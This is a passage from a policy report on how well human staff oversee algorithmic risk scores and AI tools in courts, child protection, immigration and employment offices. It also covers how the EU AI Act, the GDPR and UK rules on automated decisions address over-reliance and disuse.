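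None of this shows whether judges notice a faulty recommendation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* summarises a Maryland study that offers some evidence, because officials there sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high. When a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low, they sentenced more leniently. Allegheny's screeners did roughly the reverse, resisting scores that were too low and perhaps following some that were too high. People may most readily notice errors that conflict with their own inclinations, though two cases can't establish this.

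### Recommendations as protection from blame

Before June 2011, Kentucky's bail judges could see whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. That month, a new policy began advising them not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The calculation of risk stayed the same, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the information.

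Lenient decisions, meaning those that set no money bail, rose by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The policy also told judges to consider the risk levels, so part of this rise could have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent near the cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk would have been obvious to any judge.

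Since the judges had learned almost nothing new about these defendants, Albright suggests that the consequences of a mistake had changed for the judges. If a judge releases someone without bail and that person commits another crime, the judge can cite the recommendation to defend the decision.

Stevenson and Doleac found signs of the same thing in Virginia, where a separate tool for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended range of sentences. After the state introduced it, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 24 per cent shorter. Several judges said in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. A low score may have given judges the confidence to be lenient.

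Kentucky's judges nevertheless overrode the new advice in large numbers. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that full compliance would have raised the release rate by 37 percentage points, but it rose by 4. Albright found in the 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that Black defendants gained less from the recommendations than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who handled more Black defendants responded less to them.

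### Staff who answer to managers

Judges have unusual independence. Staff in an employment office or an immigration agency have supervisors, and they seem to override much less.

Poland's public employment offices used to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, a clerk interviewed each person on a computer, and the software gave every answer between 0 and 8 points. The total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2 per cent of people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the roughly one third the system classed as lacking "employment potential" lost access to most job programmes and could not appeal.

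Clerks using the Polish system could change a profile but rarely did. *How Context Matters*, a mixed-methods study of that system, argues that the usual explanation, automation bias, focuses on mental shortcuts and leaves out the setting. It identifies four kinds of influence on whether frontline staff can oversee such a system: policy, the organisation, the staff's professionalism and the technology.

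Features of the Polish system suggest how some of these might work. Nobody had published the scoring rules, so a clerk who doubted a profile would have struggled to show which answer was responsible. The interview also forced people's circumstances into fixed categories, such as the 22 possible answers to the question about their main obstacle to finding work. A clerk who disliked the likely result could have picked a different answer, much as one Allegheny screener held back allegations to keep a score down. The small number of recorded changes therefore doesn't prove that clerks agreed with the profiles.

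US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which decides whether to detain people facing deportation, provides a clearer test. Its software could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017 the agency stopped the software from recommending release and cut referrals by two thirds. The software then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that the chance of release fell from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

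Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release people but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Once the software was recommending detention for nearly everyone, officers disagreed with those recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors then reversed more of their decisions to release.

If the officers had been checking the software's judgement, they should have objected much more often when it stopped distinguishing between cases. They may have followed the new recommendations because they took them as an instruction from management, rather than because of automation bias, and the supervisors' behaviour suggests that this interpretation would have been right. An agency that controls both the software and the careers of the people checking it can change policy through the software, and the staff's signatures will make each decision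 look like an individual judgement.

### What experiments show on average

Experiments provide a broader test of whether people improve on a tool's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

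People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). An agency may therefore find that a score helps its staff even though the staff do not improve on the score.

The average hides a sharp division. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI alone was better, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each task:

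| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the earlier formula gives the same minimum for each. To improve on the AI, people had to be at least 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. They did so in the bird task but not in the hotel review task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

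*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss returned in a larger synthesis limited to generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents searched the literature and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included AI working alone, so the second comparison rests on a small part of the evidence. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

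In the newer synthesis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways too. The larger Colorado county had a similar arrangement, with the score summarising a family's history while the team considered the new allegation.

Experiments may also underestimate what people could learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included any such feedback. When people had explanations from the AI but no feedback, the person and the AI together did clearly worse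 than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30) but uncertain. None of the studies had randomly varied feedback, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

### Eight ways a workplace differs from a laboratory

The table shows each condition's likely effect on how often staff follow an aid and how well they tell its wrong outputs from its right ones.

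| Workplace condition | Following the aid | Telling right from wrong | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | Less | Better for some staff, worse for others | Angelova and colleagues |
| Real stakes | More, if the aid advises the safer-looking choice | No clear gain | Angelova and colleagues; Hausman |
| Little feedback | Probably more | Probably worse | Dietvorst and colleagues; Berger and colleagues |
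| Training before the tool arrived | Probably less | Possibly better | *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* |
| Team decisions | Less, if the team decides first | Unknown | Eiermann and colleagues; Skitka |
| Accountability | More, if the aid offers cover | Mixed | Albright; Skitka and colleagues |
| Heavy workload | Usually more | Worse | Parasuraman and Manzey |
| Costly overrides | More | Depends on which overrides the cost deters | Kawakami and colleagues; Hausman |

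The best argument for keeping a person involved is that they may have information the model lacks, and many experiments leave this out. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiment on predicting students' success, participants and the model saw the same eight facts, so participants had no special reason to disagree with it. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which AI predictions helped radiologists only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient. But extra information can also mislead. In Angelova and colleagues' own study of bail decisions, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor reason to detain someone.

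Stakes and accountability are hard to separate at work, because staff mostly answer for mistakes that become visible. Voters may hear about a released defendant's new crime, but they won't learn that a detained defendant would have behaved well. In the laboratory experiment where accountability reduced errors, students answered for their overall performance or accuracy, so both kinds of mistake counted against them. Judges facing an election answer mainly for releasing people who commit new crimes, which may be why the election made them follow more advice to detain without improving their decisions.

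In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who saw how a good model performed were less willing to use it, but people also need to see outcomes to learn where a tool fails. Frontline staff see few outcomes, so they are less likely to abandon a good tool but also less likely to discover which kinds of case it gets wrong.

The evidence on earlier training is weak. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it had helped Allegheny's screeners cope with wrong scores, but nobody has tested this by comparing how staff with and without that training handle the same wrong scores. Experience made no difference among bail judges, but that finding is only loosely relevant, because the city had used risk scores since the mid-2000s and even a long-serving judge might never have worked without them.

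No study has properly tested whether working in teams changes how people use algorithmic scores. Pairs did no better than individuals in Skitka's flight simulator, and the Douglas County teams may have resisted scores because they saw them late, not because they were working together. A trial would need to give the same cases and scores to teams and to people working alone.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research which found that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance. But the bail judges worked fast and still overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain. People in a hurry may do whatever is easiest, which for an experienced judge could be to follow habit.

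These services varied widely in how easily staff could override a recommendation. Judges in Virginia could freely ignore a recommendation for diversion, and they ignored most of them. In Allegheny County a supervisor had to write an explanation, and at ICE a supervisor could reverse the officer. Making overrides harder does not necessarily make them worse. Hausman cites a study by Mummolo of New York police, in which officers who had to document street stops in more detail made fewer stops, and a larger share of searches turned up contraband. The paperwork apparently discouraged the least justified stops most. Requiring an explanation could likewise discourage casual overrides of a risk score, unless staff come to believe, as some did in Allegheny County, that managers are counting the overrides and nobody reads the reasons.

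### Agreement, disagreement and false comparisons

Laboratory and field results agree most closely that people have limited ability to tell good advice from bad. In both the hotel review experiment and the bail study, the algorithm was better at the task than most of the people using it, and their interventions made the decisions worse. Both settings also show uneven treatment by race, as Green and Chen's online participants and Virginia's judges responded to scores differently for Black and white defendants.

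The studies differ on how readily people follow advice. Skitka's students obeyed most of the aid's wrong instructions. Judges in three American jurisdictions rejected many recommendations, and Allegheny's screeners investigated most of the families whose scores were mistakenly too low. The students had no stake in the outcome and no experience of the job, and they had to operate a joystick at the same time. But professionals making real decisions can also defer to software, as ICE officers did when they followed nearly every recommendation to detain. Judges may have rejected more recommendations than immigration officers did more because of their independence than their skill.

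Some findings seem to conflict only because the studies measured different things. An experimenter who plants a wrong instruction can count how many people follow it. Researchers studying a court can estimate how well a judge ranks defendants on average, but they seldom know which individual recommendations were wrong. A judge could catch every gross error in the data, such as a score calculated from another person's record, and still rank ordinary defendants worse than the algorithm does.

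Workplace decisions can also have several aims, whereas experiments set a single goal and pay people for reaching it. Virginia's judges were weighing blame as well as risk, and a child protection team may be asking whether a visit would help. Scoring such decisions by predictive accuracy alone will exaggerate disuse. The bail study is more convincing evidence of disuse because the law allowed those judges only one aim, and Angelova and colleagues obtained similar results when they counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society. The comparison with laboratory results also fails for ICE if the officers were obeying a policy, since no laboratory measure of reliance distinguishes trusting a machine from obeying an employer.

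The court results show that experienced professionals can override a score for years, confidently and at a normal rate, while making decisions worse. This is a reason for caution in social work, but it does not show that a Colorado screening team does the same.

### Which agencies let researchers in

Workplace evidence comes disproportionately from agencies willing to share it. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that faults like Allegheny's are not uncommon, but that organisations rarely disclose them. A county that reports its own software fault, shares the data and lets researchers sit beside its screeners probably trains its staff better and keeps better records than most. The two Colorado counties agreed to randomised trials, which few agencies do. If careful agencies are over-represented, the child protection studies will overstate how effective human oversight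 usually is.

There are some signs of this in how researchers obtained their data. Stevenson and Doleac got Virginia's sentencing records through a public records request, which did not depend on the courts' willingness to be studied, and they found few benefits. But Kentucky's pretrial officials shared their data with Albright, and the results reflected poorly on the consistency of decisions. Courts also differ from child protection agencies in many other ways, so openness alone can't explain the contrast between them.

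Within a single field, published studies probably underrepresent the agencies where a fault could persist longest. These agencies buy a scoring tool, give staff an hour's training and never compare the scores with what happened to families, so they have no findings to publish. An inspectorate or government department could fill the gap by auditing a sample of decisions at randomly chosen agencies, instead of waiting for volunteers.

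## Whether legal requirements for human oversight work

An agency may have a legal duty to keep a person in charge of its software even if it never compares the software's scores with what happened to families. In Europe, this duty comes from the EU's AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, since February 2026, Britain's own version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. None of these laws applies in Allegheny County or Colorado, but the evidence from those places helps show what the rules would achieve.

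### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers, the organisations that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
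- stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These requirements cover abilities and powers rather than results. The article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or any other measure of effectiveness. A provider that supplied a good manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button could make a strong case that it had complied, even if the staff who use the system never noticed a wrong score.

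The first requirement would still change some current practice. An agency subject to Article 14 would find it hard to defend telling its staff as little about the model as Allegheny County told its screeners.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. This system-level oversight would have mattered in Allegheny, where wrong scores kept appearing for about 17 months.

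Deployers must keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is too short for a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. An agency that deleted its logs after six months would lose the record of what the software displayed long before it could learn which predictions were right.

Deployers that use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people about its use. When a hotline screens out a report about a family, the family often never learns that anyone reported them, so this duty could change child protection more than the rules on oversight do.

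### Which social work tools the Act covers, and when

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The entry closest to social work, point 5(a), covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include tools that rank applicants for social housing or share out limited hours of home care. The guidelines' list of social services includes social assistance, employment services, housing support and childcare, but not child protection.

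It is therefore unclear whether point 5(a) covers a score like Colorado's. Families don't apply for an investigation, and few would call one a benefit. But the guidelines include services that people receive without applying, and screening determines which families are offered help. If point 5(a) does cover such a score, the provider could not use the Act's exemptions for minor tasks, because they exclude systems that profile people. The final guidelines ought to settle the question, since an error in a child protection score can do more harm than an error in a housing queue.

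AI note-taking is easier to classify. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page describes a tool that transcribes a case handler's conversation with an applicant for public assistance and writes a summary to inform the decision. The tool falls within point 5(a), but the Commission exempts it as a narrow procedural task if the case handler was present and "is able to check the summary". It also exempts software that summarises medical reports if the case handler must review the relevant information before deciding.

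These tools are exempt from Article 14 because a person can check them, but Article 14 exists to make sure that a person can oversee a system effectively, so the reasoning is circular. The exemption has some basis, since a case handler who was in the room can correct an invented sentence. But the LSE researchers found that Gemma described women's needs less seriously than men's, and nobody can see that from one summary. The exemption therefore removes the duty to design for oversight from tools whose worst fault reviewers can't find by checking individual cases.

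The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the guidelines' general approach. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the guidelines, because it does not change what the system is for.

None of these duties binds a social services department yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates to 27 July 2026. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Systems that public authorities already use seem to have until 2 August 2030 to comply (McCann FitzGerald, *Essential Services Spotlight*). So there is no field evidence on whether Article 14 works, and there won't be much for several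 years.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the exceptions as explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to data about health or ethnicity, which is common in child protection files.

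Article 22 doesn't cover a decision that a human reviews, but European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that the human involvement must be meaningful and not a token review. An agency can't avoid the rule by having someone click "approve" on every score.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended Article 22 of the GDPR in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated the probability that someone would repay a loan and passed this score to lenders, who made the decisions, so it could argue that it had made no decision itself. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", as Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* reports. The CJEU ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision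 if a third party "draws strongly" on it.

Whether the ruling applies depends on how people use a score in practice, rather than on who is formally responsible for the decision. Poland's employment profiles would have been a natural candidate, because clerks rarely changed them. Allegheny's mandatory flag would be a weaker candidate, because staff investigated only about two thirds of the reports that displayed it.

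It is less clear how the ruling applies when the same agency calculates the score and makes the decision, or how often people must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The phrase "almost all cases" describes one dispute and doesn't set a minimum.

A test based on how often people follow a score has the same weakness as counting overrides. A lender could move further from "almost all cases" by approving a random tenth of the applicants with low scores, which would make its decisions look less automated without improving them.

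A later ruling helps the people a system scores. Rijo reports that in 2025 the CJEU required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in an automated decision. An organisation that wants to withhold its method as a trade secret has to put that claim to a court or the competent authority. If a father could see that a score counted his years in jail as a danger to a child he never meets, he would be better placed than most screeners to point out the mistake.

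### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

Britain has made automated decisions easier to take while writing a test of human involvement into statute. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may make significant decisions this way if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

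Tighter limits still apply to health, ethnicity and other sensitive data. To screen child protection reports with software alone, a council would need either explicit consent from the person concerned or both a substantial public interest and a legal basis, such as a law authorising the decision. Most councils will therefore want to show that a human was meaningfully involved.

In its March 2026 draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes what human oversight of automated decision-making (ADM) requires. The reviewer should consider the decision while it can still change and have the authority to change it. They should understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and take into account the data behind the decision. They should do this for every decision, because spot checks are not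 enough, and the organisation should record how they were involved.

The ICO has already found organisations that fail this test without realising it. In its report on recruitment software, *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. One hiring manager was trained to review every candidate's score, but read the applications marked green, looked at some of the amber ones and glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button.

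This finding has a parallel in child protection, where a busy screener may study the high-scoring reports and close the low-scoring ones after a glance. By the ICO's reasoning, the screener would be meaningfully involved in decisions about the high-scoring reports but not the low-scoring ones, which include the reports on every child the software has wrongly rated as safe.

Employers' own descriptions are a poor guide to whether human oversight works. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84 per cent said that they check the output and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study would presumably also have said that they check the output.

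The British rules aren't final. The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026), and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions is to follow. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance as forthcoming. Ministers can also define by regulation which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

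### Staff who reject a useful tool

All three laws address misuse. Article 14 explicitly mentions over-reliance, so *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) interprets automation bias in the Act as too much trust in AI output. The European and British data protection rules concern people who defer to software so completely that they add nothing of their own.

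None of the three directly addresses disuse. Article 14 gives the overseer the power to disregard an output "in any particular situation" and doesn't require a good reason. A social worker who ignores every score makes decisions that are not automated, so Article 22 and its British replacement do not apply to them. Article 26 comes closest to a rule on disuse, since it requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the instructions require staff to consult the score in each case, a social worker who never opens it could breach them, but one who opens it and dismisses it would not.

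A regulator that looks only for rubber-stamping could therefore suspect the more accurate workers. With the good tool in the earlier table, the regulator would single out the deferential worker, who makes half as many errors as the wary one.

There are reasonable grounds for the asymmetry. Lawmakers wrote these rules to protect people from decisions that no person had considered, and a family whose social worker ignores the score still gets a human decision. Other laws already require agencies to protect children competently, with or without software. A legal duty to give weight to a score could also do harm, because staff would probably take it as an instruction to agree with the score. US immigration officers seem to have responded this way when their software recommended detention for nearly everyone.

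But the law's silence on disuse may harm children. In the larger Colorado county, children appear to have come to more harm when teams could not see the score, and a team that routinely ignored it might do no better. The law can reasonably let individual social workers disagree with the score, but it is harder to justify letting agencies avoid checking whether their staff are failing to use a tool that would protect children. Regulators could interpret the duty to monitor in Article 26 as requiring this check.

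### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial and loan experiments with Chen, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 does. Others stress that staff keep their discretion, or require human input to be meaningful.

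Green first argues, on empirical grounds, that people can't do what human oversight policies require of them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is and override it in the wrong cases, and explanations and training have not reliably helped.

The second step is that when a government relies on such people anyway, the promise of human oversight makes a flawed or controversial tool look acceptable, so an agency adopts software that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. When something goes wrong, vendors can say that their product only advises, managers can say that a professional made the decision, and the blame falls on the frontline worker, who had the least power over the tool. On this view, a weak oversight rule is worse than none because it removes the pressure to ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all.

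Green would put the burden on institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

The first step of the argument is strong for some settings but too sweeping for others. It fits the bail judges, 90 per cent of whom did worse than the algorithm. It fits Allegheny's screeners less well, because they investigated most of the families whose scores were mistakenly too low, although some screeners may have been ignoring the score. The Colorado trial also suggests that people can do better with a score than without one. So even when people are bad at catching a tool's errors, that is not always a sufficient reason to reject the tool. This doesn't refute Green, whose claim is about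 whether people catch those errors.

The second step depends less on experiments. The Commission's exemption for AI summaries is a nearly pure example of that step, because it excuses the tool from the stricter rules on the grounds that a person can check the output.

### Conditions under which oversight could work

The main reply to Green is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly, and that the conditions for good oversight can be specified. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

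Each condition corresponds to a different failure in the agencies and courts described so far. Supervisors in Allegheny had the formal power to override, but some felt that managers were counting their overrides. Colorado teams saw a score of 17 without being told what had produced it, so they had only partial knowledge. Self-control includes being alert and rested enough to act on what one knows, which a long queue makes harder. Virginia's judges had power and knowledge, but many cared more about being lenient with young defendants than about correcting the score's predictions.

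The AI Act covers the first two conditions fairly well, through the power to override and the duties on information and training. It touches on the third by warning about automation bias and requiring "necessary support", which a court might read as including time. It does little about the fourth.

Green accepts human oversight where evidence supports it, and his critics accept that it often fails, but in practice they disagree about who has to prove what, and when. The AI Act requires the provider to show that it has designed the tool for oversight, while Green would require the agency to show, before it buys the tool, that its own staff can oversee it. The bail judges and the Colorado teams performed very differently, which suggests that a design that works in one office may fail in another, so Green's requirement seems better.

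### Experiments on oversight of the legal kind

The closest test of the law's intended effect is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's own Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one that its designers had programmed to be fair.

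The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

This is a serious result for Article 14, which relies on people like these to protect fundamental rights. A recruiter who sees one recommendation at a time has little chance of noticing that a system favours men, because any single choice may be defensible. The professionals may have missed the bias even if they were quite good at catching absurd recommendations. The experiment shows that reviewing individual cases is the wrong safeguard against this kind of discrimination, but it does not show how well people catch errors that are visible in the case itself.

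Article 14 of the Act requires overseers to be aware of automation bias. In Skitka's older flight-simulator experiment, explaining commission and omission errors to participants beforehand reduced only the commission errors. Awareness may therefore help a screener resist a wrong high score more than it helps her notice a danger that the score doesn't reflect.

Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately verify each match made by most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, but no such rule applies to social services. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, although the pairs shared a cockpit. Verifying matches separately, as the Act requires, should make one person less likely to repeat the other's mistake.

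### Blame for following and for overriding

The laws on oversight put most duties on organisations. In October 2026 the ICO repeated that companies remain responsible for personal data even when their AI acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*). The AI Act likewise addresses providers and deployers and doesn't make the individual overseer liable for a missed error. But social workers also answer to employers, professional regulators, courts and newspapers, which usually start from the harm to a child and work back to the person who closed the case.

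How much blame a worker can expect depends on what other people are able to see afterwards.

| Score | Worker's decision | What others later see | Worker's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly low | Follows it and screens out | A harmed child | Can point to the score |
| Rightly high | Overrides it and screens out | A harmed child and a recorded warning | Very exposed |
| Wrongly high | Follows it and investigates | Usually nothing | Safe |
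| Rightly low | Overrides it and investigates | Usually nothing | Safe |

An experiment with mock jurors supports the contrast between the first two rows. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked American adults about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed abnormality. When the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, about 73 per cent sided with the patient if an AI system had flagged it, compared with 56 per cent if no AI was used. If the AI had also missed the bleed, 50 per cent did, which was not significantly different from the result with no AI.

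Rejecting a correct warning thus hurt the radiologist considerably, while agreeing with the machine when it was wrong gave little or no protection. Kentucky's bail judges, by contrast, seem to have used an official recommendation to shield themselves from blame. A recommendation with the state's authority may protect people better than one from a product their employer bought. The scores that social workers use fall somewhere between the two, and nobody has run the same experiment with a child protection case.

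These incentives encourage workers to investigate, which means following high scores and overriding low ones, rather than simply agreeing with the tool. Researchers have witnessed only three changes of mind, two in Douglas County and one in Allegheny, and all fit this pattern, going from screening out to further action.

Under the earlier formula, a worker should override a screen-out only if the catch rate divided by the false override rate exceeds a minimum ratio. For a tool that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, that minimum was 1.8 for an agency that considers a missed case five times as bad as a needless investigation. If a worker personally fears a missed case ten times as much as a needless visit, the minimum falls to 0.9. Overriding low scores at random gives a ratio of 1, so it is in the worker's own interest, though not in the interest of the families who receive the visits.

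Two social workers can leave the same record of overrides for different reasons. One may send investigators to low-scoring families because of something in the case, while the other does so out of fear for their job, since a needless visit is unlikely to get them fired.

The ICO recognised part of this problem as early as 2019, when it argued that reviewers should be sceptical and should not be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). An agency can easily follow that advice when a supervisor overrides the system to open an investigation. It would also have to support a supervisor who screened out a family with a score of 19 for good reasons and recorded them, even if the child later came to harm.

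## Turning staff disagreement into a check on the system

Recording the reason for an override can protect the supervisor and also help the agency find faults in its software. If five supervisors write in the same month that a family's earlier reports are missing from the screen, the software probably has a fault, but the agency will miss it unless someone reads those reasons together.

### From an override to a change in the tool

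An agency can connect individual overrides to decisions about the tool in four steps:

1. Staff record their judgement before the output appears, then their final decision and the reason for it. The software stores the output it displayed.
2. An analyst groups the overrides by reason and type of case.
3. The analyst investigates any cluster by recalculating the scores from the original records.
4. Someone with authority over the tool repairs it, restricts it or withdraws it.

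Unless a team records its judgement before seeing the score, an analyst can't tell whether a team that agreed with the score followed it or reached the same view on its own. Douglas County's teams already make a provisional decision before they see the score, so they would only have to write it down.

The reasons for disagreement should fit a short list, because each calls for a different response. "A record is missing" suggests a data fault. "We know something the tool does not use" may mean that the tool is working as designed and the worker is adding what it lacks. "No investigator is free" is about staffing, and would have been the honest entry for the Allegheny supervisor who screened out a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare investigators. The list also needs an entry for staff who think the tool predicts the wrong thing. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A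 Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, spent eight months in a child welfare agency and concluded that both caseworkers and managers need to trust the outcome such tools aim at. If the two groups disagree about that outcome, analysts will mistake a policy dispute for a series of errors.

Some clusters of disagreement will arise by chance. If an analyst tests 40 types of case and each has a 1 in 20 chance of standing out by luck, about two will stand out even when the tool is working perfectly. Other clusters will have a real cause outside the model, which better predictions would not fix. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert that appeared because doctors opened a medication list before pharmacists had finished their part of it.

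During an investigation, the agency can hide the score for the affected type of case and keep showing it for the rest. The agency should decide beforehand how many similar reports trigger an investigation and who can switch the tool off. In the EU, the law sometimes requires a deployer of a high-risk system to suspend it.

### What hospitals learned from angry comments

Hospitals have tried something similar with the alerts clinicians see when they prescribe drugs or open a patient's record. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, clinicians who overrode an alert could type a comment, but nobody used the comments to look for faulty alerts until a student researcher happened to notice how annoyed some of the clinicians were.

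Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then examined the 120 alert rules that had attracted at least ten comments, checking a sample of the comments against patients' records. They found 62 broken rules, which had fired at least once against their own stated logic, and 13 more that failed to account for something important in a patient's chart. Together these made up more than a quarter of all the rules in use. One rule kept recommending a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients already taking the beta blocker carvedilol, because the software listed carvedilol under a different class. Another warned about potassium levels whenever the laboratory had entered text instead of a number. After the hospital repaired that rule, its alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

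Aaron and colleagues also tested ways of finding the broken rules without reading every comment. When they ranked rules by how often people commented, 8 of the top 20 had a fault, fewer than the 12 or so that a random choice would have found. When they ranked rules by the share of comments containing angry words or punctuation, 16 of the top 20 had a fault. The hospital group now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts.

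Risk scores are harder to check this way. An analyst can establish that an alert rule misfired because its logic is stated, but a score of 14 can be a poor guide to one family even when the software works correctly. The method should work best for catching wrong or missing inputs, which caused the problem in Allegheny County.

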